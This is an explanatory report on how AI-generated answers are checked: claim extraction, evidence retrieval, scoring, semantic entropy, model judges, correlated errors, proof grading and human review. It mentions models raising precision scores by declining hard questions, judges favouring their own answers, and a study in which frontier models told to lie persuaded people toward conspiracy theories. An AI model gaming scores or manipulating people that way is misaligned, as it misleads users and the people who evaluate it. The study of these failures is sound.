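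A query may also check only part of a claim. One newspaper article reported two fatal accidents at Malaysia Airlines in a single year and called them the airline's first since 1995. CEDAR's query looks up the number of fatal accidents at the airline from 2000 to 2014, and CEDAR marks the claim correct because the result is 2. That result doesn't show that both accidents happened in a single year, or that there were none from 1996 to 1999. The query has the same weakness as a formal theorem that leaves out part of what its author meant.

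*Evergreen* (2026) checks claims that summarise a large collection of records, using database queries in which a model also interprets the records' text. With a strong model it reached an F1 score of 0.94, and its optimisations cut the cost to about a third. With a much weaker model it still reached 0.87, at a seventh of the cost of the best competing system, which scored 0.83.

### Claims that change when a program splits them

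A correct verdict on an extracted claim can be wrong for the original sentence. Wan and colleagues examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer about philosophy and found problems with 39 of them. One sentence stated that mathematical truths like "2+2=4" are necessarily true. SAFE turned part of it into the claim that a truth is necessarily true. Wan and colleagues classify this claim as a tautology, but without the word "mathematical" it is false. For example, it may be true that it rained yesterday, but it isn't necessarily true.

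Other claims no longer made clear what they were about. "The implications are significant" can't lead to a useful search because nobody can tell which implications it refers to. If a program splits off "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without naming the film, the search may find a different film, and the verdict will be about that one.

Splitting also produces duplicates. SAFE treated "justified using reason" and "justified using logic" as separate claims, then extracted both again from a later sentence. An answer that repeats one correct fact in several forms therefore gets credit for it several times. SAFE's relevance check also wrongly deleted the definition of one of the two kinds of knowledge the answer was about.

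Later systems make fewer of these mistakes. A model that reviewed VeriScore's claims found 92 to 96 percent of them acceptable, but it also found that VeriScore had missed 10 to 19 claims for every 100 it extracted. When annotators checked FastFact's claims, they left about 15 per answer unchanged, removed or revised about two, and added about two that the program had missed.

Claimify, the system in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), extracts a claim only if it has high confidence in the correct reading of the sentence. This avoids wrong claims but leaves ambiguous sentences unchecked. *FineVerify* (2026), which checks answers to research questions, tells the model to produce the smallest set of statements that would establish the answer, which discourages needless splitting. A person can guard against extraction errors by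 comparing each claim with the original sentence before reading its verdict.

### When the search finds the wrong evidence

Finding evidence is often harder than judging a claim against it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence that several fact-checking systems had found with evidence that human annotators had selected, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

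Poor evidence can be worse than none. Language models judged climate science claims from social media less accurately when given search results. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the claim beat two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. This is probably partly because the wording of these claims reveals the answer, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the test. But the systems' results also varied widely by subject. The system that did best on biomedical claims had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on those claims and 0.31 on the climate claims.

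Evidence against a claim about a recent event may be out of date. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved two days after Alpöge announced his proof. A program that checked the news against that page would have found an authoritative source that seemed to contradict it. A verdict of "false" is suspect when all its sources are older than the event, and searching again a week later may reverse it.

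Several pages may also depend on one source. FastFact's verdict on smartphone sales came with ten passages of evidence, eight from one web page of statistics and two from one economics paper. The web page credits its sales figures to Statista and the paper cites Gartner, but the rounded figures match for 2007 and 2015, the only two years the paper mentions, so they may well come from the same count.

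The web page was also unreliable. One sentence gave smartphone shipments in 2023 as 43 billion, but the page's table gave sales of 1.34 billion. FastFact happened to need only the table.

AI-written pages make this kind of dependence worse. Suppose an assistant invents 1871 as Holm's birth year, and an automatically generated website of artists' biographies publishes it. The next program that checks the year will find a page that supports it, or several once other sites have copied the page. The pages may share whole phrases or an odd mistake, and none will cite a source for the year. The checker has to trace the year to a source older than the copies, such as a baptism record or an old exhibition catalogue.

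Even a careful search can't settle some questions. Xie and colleagues examined 135 of FIRE's failures and attributed 15 to disputed questions, such as whether Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco. FIRE can only return "true" or "false", so its verdict may depend on which side's page came up first. FastFact can also return "conflicting evidence", so the reader learns that there is a dispute.

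The other failures had mixed causes. Missing or wrong evidence accounted for 30, and wrong knowledge inside the model for 16. In 11 cases the test's own label was probably wrong. In 33, the "claim" was too vague to check or wasn't a claim, such as one that consisted only of the name Elvis Presley.

### What a verdict means

As with citations, "supported" means that a claim agrees with the evidence the program found, not that it is true. If every page about Holm gives the same wrong birth year, a program that works perfectly will still label the year supported.

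"Unsupported" is even less informative, because it covers claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which there was no evidence. In Wan and colleagues' human-labelled answers, 18.5 percent of the claims were unsupported, but the evidence contradicted only 8.1 percent. The systems also handle missing evidence differently:

| System | What happens if it finds no evidence |
|---|---|
| FActScore | It counts the claim as unsupported |
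| BAFE | It counts the claim as a factual error |
| FastFact | It reports "not enough evidence" but scores the claim as unsupported |
| FIRE | It answers "true" or "false", if necessary from the model's memory |
| CEDAR | It marks the claim correct if no method produces a query that runs |

If no website mentions Holm's birth, BAFE would report an error in the answer, while FIRE might report that the year is true. Neither result is evidence of when she was born. A user therefore needs to see the passage each verdict is based on, and should treat a verdict without one as the model's guess.

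### What a precision score leaves out

FActScore's formula measures *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that have support, and doesn't penalize omissions. Suppose one biography of Holm makes four claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 36 are supported. The first scores 100 percent and the second 90, although the second contains nine times as many supported facts. A model can also raise its average by declining hard questions, because the average excludes questions it declines.

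Precision tends to fall as answers get longer. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5 percent of the claims had support, compared with 90.5 percent at about 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably and then uses less reliable ones. Ranking models by precision alone therefore favours those that write less.

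SAFE tried to correct for this by choosing a number *K* of supported claims that a good answer should contain. An answer with *S* supported claims gets a recall of *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score F1@K combines recall with precision:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If *K* is 40, the short biography has a recall of 0.1 and a score of 0.18, while the long one scores 0.90. Wan and colleagues object that researchers usually set *K* from the answers of the models they are testing, so the standard changes with the models. They also point out that adding trivial facts to an answer that has already reached *K* does not lower its score.

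FastFact replaces *K* with the number of valid claims that people found in the same answer, and lowers the score if the program's count of supported claims differs from that number. This helps detect bad splitting, but it doesn't measure omissions, because if a biography leaves out Holm's birth year, the number people find falls by one.

None of these scores depends on which facts are missing. An answer about a medicine could state its name, dose, manufacturer and year of approval correctly, omit that it is dangerous in pregnancy, and still have perfect precision. To catch the omission, the checker needs a list of what the answer should contain, and someone who knows the subject has to write it.

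## Asking a model to check without outside evidence

If a search for Anna Holm's birthplace finds nothing, a user can still ask the model again, measure how confident it is, or have a model grade the answer. These checks need only extra model calls, but they bring in no new evidence. Majumdar points out that retrieved documents and tools raise the limit on how reliable an answer can be. Asking the same question ten times can show that the model is guessing, but it doesn't raise that limit because it can't supply a birthplace the model never learned.

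### Sampling and voting

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. Models generate text partly at random, so a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next. Taking the most common answer is called *self-consistency* or majority voting. It suits answers that a program can compare directly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority of 11 independent samples is right about 75 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

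Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried voting with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on four sets of mathematics and exam questions. The model's first answer was right 68.4 percent of the time on average, and the majority of 100 answers 72.2 percent. For 91.9 percent of the questions, at least one of the 100 answers was right, so voting captured only about a sixth of the possible improvement. (Three of the four sets are multiple choice, where 100 attempts will sometimes include the right letter by luck.)

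### Semantic entropy

Simple counting fails when the answers are sentences, because "Bergen" and "Holm was born in Bergen" look different to a program. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Start a group with the first answer, then compare each later answer with one member of every existing group until it matches.
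3. Treat two answers as a match if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement, once in each direction.
4. Start a new group for any answer without a match.
5. Divide each group's size by ten to get its share *p*ᵢ, and compute the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

If seven answers say Bergen, two say Oslo and one says Stavanger, the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

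The score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. A score of 0.80 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice between 2.2 equally likely answers. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences would score 2.30 even if they all named Bergen. Grouping the answers in the order given here takes 11 comparisons, or up to 22 model calls on top of the ten samples.

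For longer texts, the program extracts the claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping can go wrong. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the exact day probably didn't matter for this question.

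More fundamentally, semantic entropy detects only *confabulations*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model has learned from several copied web pages that Holm was born in Oslo, all ten samples may give Oslo as the answer. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a fact the model learned correctly. A low score is good evidence that the model isn't guessing, but much weaker evidence that it is right.

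### Confidence inside the model

Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can also see the probability it computes for each possible next piece of text. A program can use these probabilities to calculate the entropy over exact wordings. Another method is to show the model several of its own answers, ask it whether the main one is true, and read the probability it gives to "true".

A third method uses the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes just before producing its output. Researchers collect hidden states for many questions with known answers and train a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model answered correctly. The classifier then gives a confidence score for the model's answers to new questions.

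Farquhar and colleagues compared all these methods on 30 combinations of models and question types. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" | 0.698 |
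| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the hidden state | 0.687 |

Even the best method ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a fifth of the time. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different collection, as they usually would for someone checking a new kind of question. The models tested date from 2023, and the second method improved with model size, so the methods could rank differently today.

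### Asking a model for a verdict

A *model judge* reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict, which may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score from 1 to 10, or a choice between two answers. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. A *reward model* is a related tool trained to output a score directly.

Asking a model to check its own work may achieve very little. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison, having a model verify its own 100 answers and pick one did no better on average than taking the first answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models score their own answers out of 10, and every model's most common score was 10.

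### The generation–verification gap

A judge helps only if it is better at recognising right answers than the model is at producing them. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*, but they measure it in several ways. Song and colleagues let a judge filter a model's answers and define the gap as

accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers.

If 40 of 100 answers are right and the judge keeps 50, of which 30 are right, accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing the gap by the room for improvement, here 60 points, gives a relative gap of one third. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses majority voting as the judge and finds a positive gap on three of its test sets.

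Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same name for how far a judge falls short of a perfect one. In the example, a perfect judge would always pick a right answer, so a judge that picked one 60 percent of the time would leave a gap of 40 percentage points. A better judge therefore makes Song's gap larger and Saad-Falcon's smaller, so whether a smaller gap is good or bad depends on which definition is used.

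The table shows results for Qwen-2, an open model family, judging its own answers to trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Song and colleagues expected a large gap on Sudoku, because a finished grid is easy to check, and little or no gap on trivia.

| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy of all answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 72 | 41.5% | 0.3 at best |
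| Sudoku | 7 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Sudoku | 72 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result makes sense if a model either learned a fact or didn't. The Sudoku result is more surprising because a short program can check a grid, yet the smaller models couldn't do it reliably even with written rules. On school mathematics, medium and large models usually improved their answers by judging them, while the smallest did not. Using a bigger model as the judge increased this improvement, while using one to write the answers reduced it because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

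### Recognising facts

Later work found that models can recognise some facts they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm the right cure before they could name it. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to confirm it.

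The gap between a model's ability to recall a fact and its ability to recognise it depends on how well the training data covers that fact. A model can do neither when coverage is too low, as with most winning lottery numbers, and can do both when coverage is high, as with recent stock market prices. Basketball scores from 2013 fall in between. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for half of these games, but when shown scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones.

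Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about one of those scores, Alice is right, and GPT 5.4 judges each proposal separately. If its two errors are independent, the outcomes are:

- it accepts only Alice's score: 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70 percent;
- it accepts only Bob's: 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4 percent;
- it accepts both: about 10 percent;
- it rejects both: about 18 percent.

If the model accepts exactly one score, that score is very probably right, but more than a quarter of the disputes remain unresolved.

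This result probably differs from Song's trivia result partly because Song's models judged their own errors, while Davidson and colleagues supplied altered scores. A model is likely to find its own mistake more plausible than someone else's, and plausible errors are generally harder to reject. For example, "The capital of France is London" is far harder to reject than "The capital of France is Banana".

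Facts that change are particularly hard for a model to check. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version in the training data, the models gave the new answer to an open question but confirmed both versions when asked to check them. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the American music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. When a fact may have changed, an open question such as "Who is the chief executive?" is therefore safer than "Is she the chief executive?"

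More reasoning didn't close the gap. At higher settings, OpenAI's models became more likely to accept correct and incorrect statements alike.

Judging may also be easier than producing in matters of taste. Davidson and colleagues note that models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own but can't match it. That gap is hard to measure because there is no agreed right answer to compare against.

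### Combining weak judges

Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 judges and reward models. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models raised accuracy only from 68.4 to 69.1 percent, partly because the inaccurate ones counted as much as the accurate ones. Weaver gives the accurate ones more weight and reached 87.7 percent, about four points lower than a perfect judge would have.

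To set the weights without a large answer key, Weaver looks at how often the judges agree. Suppose half of all answers are right and two judges each give the correct verdict with probability *a*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If they agree on 68 percent of answers, *a* must be 0.8, assuming the judges are better than chance. With more judges, the agreement rates between pairs show which judges are more accurate. Weaver also needs the share of right answers, which it estimates from a small labelled sample.

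The calculation depends on the judges making independent mistakes. Two copies of the same judge would always agree, so the formula would give both a perfect score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges brought smaller and smaller gains, which they attribute partly to biases the judges share on hard questions.

Weaver also takes a lot of compute, since 33 judges scoring 100 answers means up to 3,300 scores for a single question. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept nearly all of the accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute for checking.

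### Grading informal proofs

Many AI-written proofs, including some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, have no formal version for a proof assistant to check, but a model can read them in minutes. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions, under which the judging model looks for logical errors and unclear steps, gives a whole-number score from 0 to 7, and lists every problem it found.

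Proofs are hard to grade this way because one false step can invalidate an argument even if every later step follows correctly. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), such an error can be completely invisible on the surface.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave them 48 solutions, which experts graded from 0 to 7. They used *quadratic weighted kappa* to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between grades, so a six-mark difference counts 36 times as much as a one-mark difference.

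The agreement score between two experts was 0.76. With ordinary prompting and voting, every model scored below 0.70, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model scored 0.53.

The table gives results for four models that had the reference solution and marking scheme. The first two columns of figures use the most common of 16 grades. The last column uses MABGrader, Ospanov and colleagues' method, in which the model writes a defence of each possible grade and then repeatedly judges how fair the most promising defences are.

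| Model | Agreement with experts | Average error in marks | Agreement with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models gave too many marks, and Kimi-K2.5 gave over two too many on average. None of them is among the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may grade better. But MABGrader needs a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that a judge graded substantially better when given reference solutions in a multi-step grading process.

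Without that help, a model judge can accept wrong proofs in research mathematics. In *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and found 67 to 83 percent of them correct, depending on which model wrote the proofs. These figures are rough because the experts reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model. When the judge instead had to approve every step separately, it also rejected proofs for slips that a mathematician would ignore.

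Expert graders don't always agree either. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, agreement on the ordinary kappa scale was 0.52 to 0.57 between two experts and 0.48 to 0.64 between the experts and the model judge. The judge rated 82 percent of GPT-5's answers correct, and the experts 81 percent. But the judge sometimes classified the errors differently, and it seemed to struggle with subtle mistakes in definitions in long proofs.

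Models tend to be too strict when they grade students' work. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model with human assistants. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87 percent of the time, but graduate assistants and the model agreed only 67 percent of the time. On one later part that depended on earlier answers, agreement with the model fell to 33 percent. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the human assistants did, and it took marks off for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) saw similar harshness in six current models and added a more lenient marking policy. They recommend using models as assistants whose marks a person can audit.

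A model judging a proof can be too strict about missing routine steps, which are easy to see, and too generous about false steps in a polished argument, which are harder to see. Its objections are therefore more useful to a reader than its approval. An objection points to a line the reader can check, but after an approval the reader still has the whole proof to read. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls its automatic grader a reasonable proxy for experts but bases its main results on human grading.

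### When different models make the same mistake

Using a judge from another company seems like a way to avoid a model's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to test how much models from different companies differ.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
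|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

If a second model also fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, then at HELM's rate it would repeat 30 percent of the first model's wrong answers, compared with 17 percent if it chose among the wrong options at random. A user comparing the two models would take each match as confirmation.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Moving to two stronger models therefore reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to match. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90 percent accurate on stock market prices, yet they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

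Nearly all models share some mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. A vote among the models on those seven questions would have shown overwhelming agreement on a wrong answer.

Kim's percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, which are the ones where a second opinion helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes them by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one is wrong. This measure is closer to what someone choosing a second model needs to know.

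### What judges favour, and what training does to them

Shared errors also distort rankings. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This raised the scores of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the judge. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

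Judges can also react to features other than correctness. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured their own answers or answers in a particular position, and reward models favoured long answers. The position effect is easy to test by swapping the two answers and asking again. Song and colleagues found that it was small on average, with models choosing the first answer 56 percent of the time. Length is harder to control for, because a longer answer may be better. Fluent answers in familiar terms pose the same difficulty, as the polished but faulty proofs show.

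Training a model on a judge's verdicts can remove most of the judge's advantage. Song and colleagues had models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers, and train on the ones they accepted. After two or three rounds the advantage was close to zero, whatever the model's size. It shrank partly because the models had learned from the verdicts and become more accurate on a single attempt. But they had also become less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers and that the models settled on wrong ones.

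After such training, the judge's verdicts can be less informative than its earlier test results imply, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to find. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error rate separately for each pair of model and judge. A developer who keeps training the model has to repeat the measurement on the model's new answers.

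## Having people check

The known answers used to test a model judge usually come from people. People also make the final judgment on most answers that no program can settle. They are slow, they often disagree with each other, and a confident wrong explanation can mislead them.

### How long a check takes

Specialists with the right data at hand can check claims quickly. *Scrutinizer* (2020) timed seven experts from one institution as they checked claims about data, three by hand and four with a program that generated database queries. In 20 minutes, an expert checked about 7 claims by hand (about three minutes each) or about 23 with the program (just under a minute each). These counts include incorrect checks.

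Ordinary readers took a little longer in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), where 22 people used a set of AI tools to check an article based on data. They averaged 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, but they chose which claims to check and could skip the hard ones.

A professional fact-check involves much more work. The fact-checkers interviewed for NYU's *True or false* described selecting a claim, putting it in context, consulting data and outside experts, writing up the result with a rating, and distributing it. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) measured the delay between a rumour's appearance and its first fact-check for 63 election rumours on X. The median delay was four days, and 32 percent of the first fact-checks took more than a week. After four days, 79 percent of the posts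 had already gone out. The delays don't measure hours of work, because a team may not start on a rumour the day it appears.

In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7 percent of the fact-checking organisations surveyed had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3 percent had cut staff during the year. Social media companies have turned instead to volunteers, who write and rate notes on misleading posts. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found that volunteers were faster and that people generally trusted professionals more. Many of the volunteers' notes never appear in public because too few raters with differing views approve them.

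Research takes even longer to check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to grade AI-written papers on questions those researchers had already spent months on. They say grading at this depth takes an expert days per paper, which is one reason they studied only two. A conference reviewer may spend a few hours on a paper. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

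### The referees of the Kepler proof

Referees of mathematical proofs try to verify every line, but sometimes they can't finish. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees for *Annals of Mathematics* couldn't certify the proof as a whole, according to the Indian Express.

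Hales then set out to have a computer check his proof. Translating it into a formal language took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines. Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Formalising a proof as long as Hales's used to take more human time than refereeing it, but may now take less.

Refereeing works better when a proof is wrong. After Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw, and Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that Wiles needed another year to fix it. That one flaw was enough for the reviewer to reject the proof, and Wiles could confirm it himself. Hales's referees found no fatal error, but they had to rule out every possible flaw, including any in the computer calculations, and they had no way to do that.

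### How often checkers disagree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run.

Those two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and they agree on only half of their choices. Then each committee accepts about 12 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on about 25 in total. If they picked at random, they would disagree on about 37. The reviewers did better than chance, but mostly because they agreed on what to reject. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good.

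Fact-checkers seem to agree much more. Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, gave the same rating to 521 of the 749 claims that both had checked, or about 70 percent. Most of the differences arose because the sites use different rating scales, focused on different parts of a claim, or checked it at different times. After allowing for this, only one claim had conflicting verdicts. Whether a politician said something is a narrower question than whether a paper deserves a place at a conference, which probably explains much of the contrast. Grading proofs seems to fall in between, since the expert graders in the previous section agreed moderately.

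Training also affects how people check claims. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) compared professionals with volunteers. Given a claim about sales, a professional checks the year, finds out how shops and online retailers count purchases, and breaks the figures down by country, while a volunteer runs a search and tends to trust the general impression. Volunteers were also poor judges of difficulty. They were as accurate on claims they rated "hard" as on those they rated "medium", so a checker's feeling that a claim was easy is not a reason to skip the second check.

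### Search results or explanations

People checking a claim can read the sources or ask a model to explain whether the claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in an early experiment with 80 crowd workers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool their readers. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 with its verdict, or both. The last group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

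The model's ordinary explanation had the right verdict for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows each group's accuracy on those claims and on the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
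| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Across all the claims, people were right 73 percent of the time with the paragraphs and 74 percent with the explanation, compared with 59 percent with no help. Using the explanation took less than half as long as using the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help. 65 percent of their verdicts were wrong, compared with 51 percent for people who saw only the claim.

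Anyone who copied the model's verdicts would have scored about 78 percent, more than either group did. People accepted most of the wrong explanations and rejected some correct ones, often because of something they thought they remembered. So having a person approve a model's verdicts doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

This gets worse in one way as models improve. If a model were right 95 percent of the time and people reacted to it as they did in this experiment, they would be right about 84 percent of the time with explanations and about 78 percent with paragraphs. Explanations would seem clearly better, yet people reading them would still miss about two thirds of the model's errors, which are the reason for having a person check.

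People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model answered "false" to a true claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed the claim. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less, which would give readers fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

Showing people arguments for and against a claim reduced the damage from wrong explanations but also made people less accurate where the ordinary explanation was right. For a claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, the model's supporting argument repeated that he was third, and the opposing one said he was fifth. He was fifth, but readers couldn't tell from the two paragraphs which number the model had invented. Many people chose the argument that sounded more convincing. Adding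 Wikipedia paragraphs to an explanation didn't help significantly either, and reading both took longer than reading the paragraphs alone.

Models much newer than GPT-3.5 can mislead people too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several frontier models. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory. However, large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. These results are a good reason to check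 a persuasive answer with a second person or a different source.

People may sense that a bare verdict isn't enough. Readers in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* ran its automatic check on 58 percent of the claims they investigated, but named it the most helpful tool for only 23 percent of their verdicts. They named two of the other three tools more often.

### When most answers are right

People who expect to find no errors tend to miss more of them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener might. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Checking an AI answer is a different task, but it raises the same worry. If a model is right 99 times in 100, the checker gets little practice at finding errors and may stop looking for them.

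*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in finished changes to its code. Normally another developer reads each change before it is added to the code, and either comments on it or just approves it.

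| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 at the end. About 11 of the first 100 went in without human review, compared with roughly 99 of the 310.

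The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers could read only a fairly fixed number of changes carefully and approved the extra ones. They may have grown more trusting of AI code or run out of time, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, as the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and less reading means fewer chances to notice. The measure also misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Reviewers were still paying some attention, since changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar changes without the label.

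Developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to, report similar pressure. Of 239 people surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. The effect on review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the public code of 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is low.

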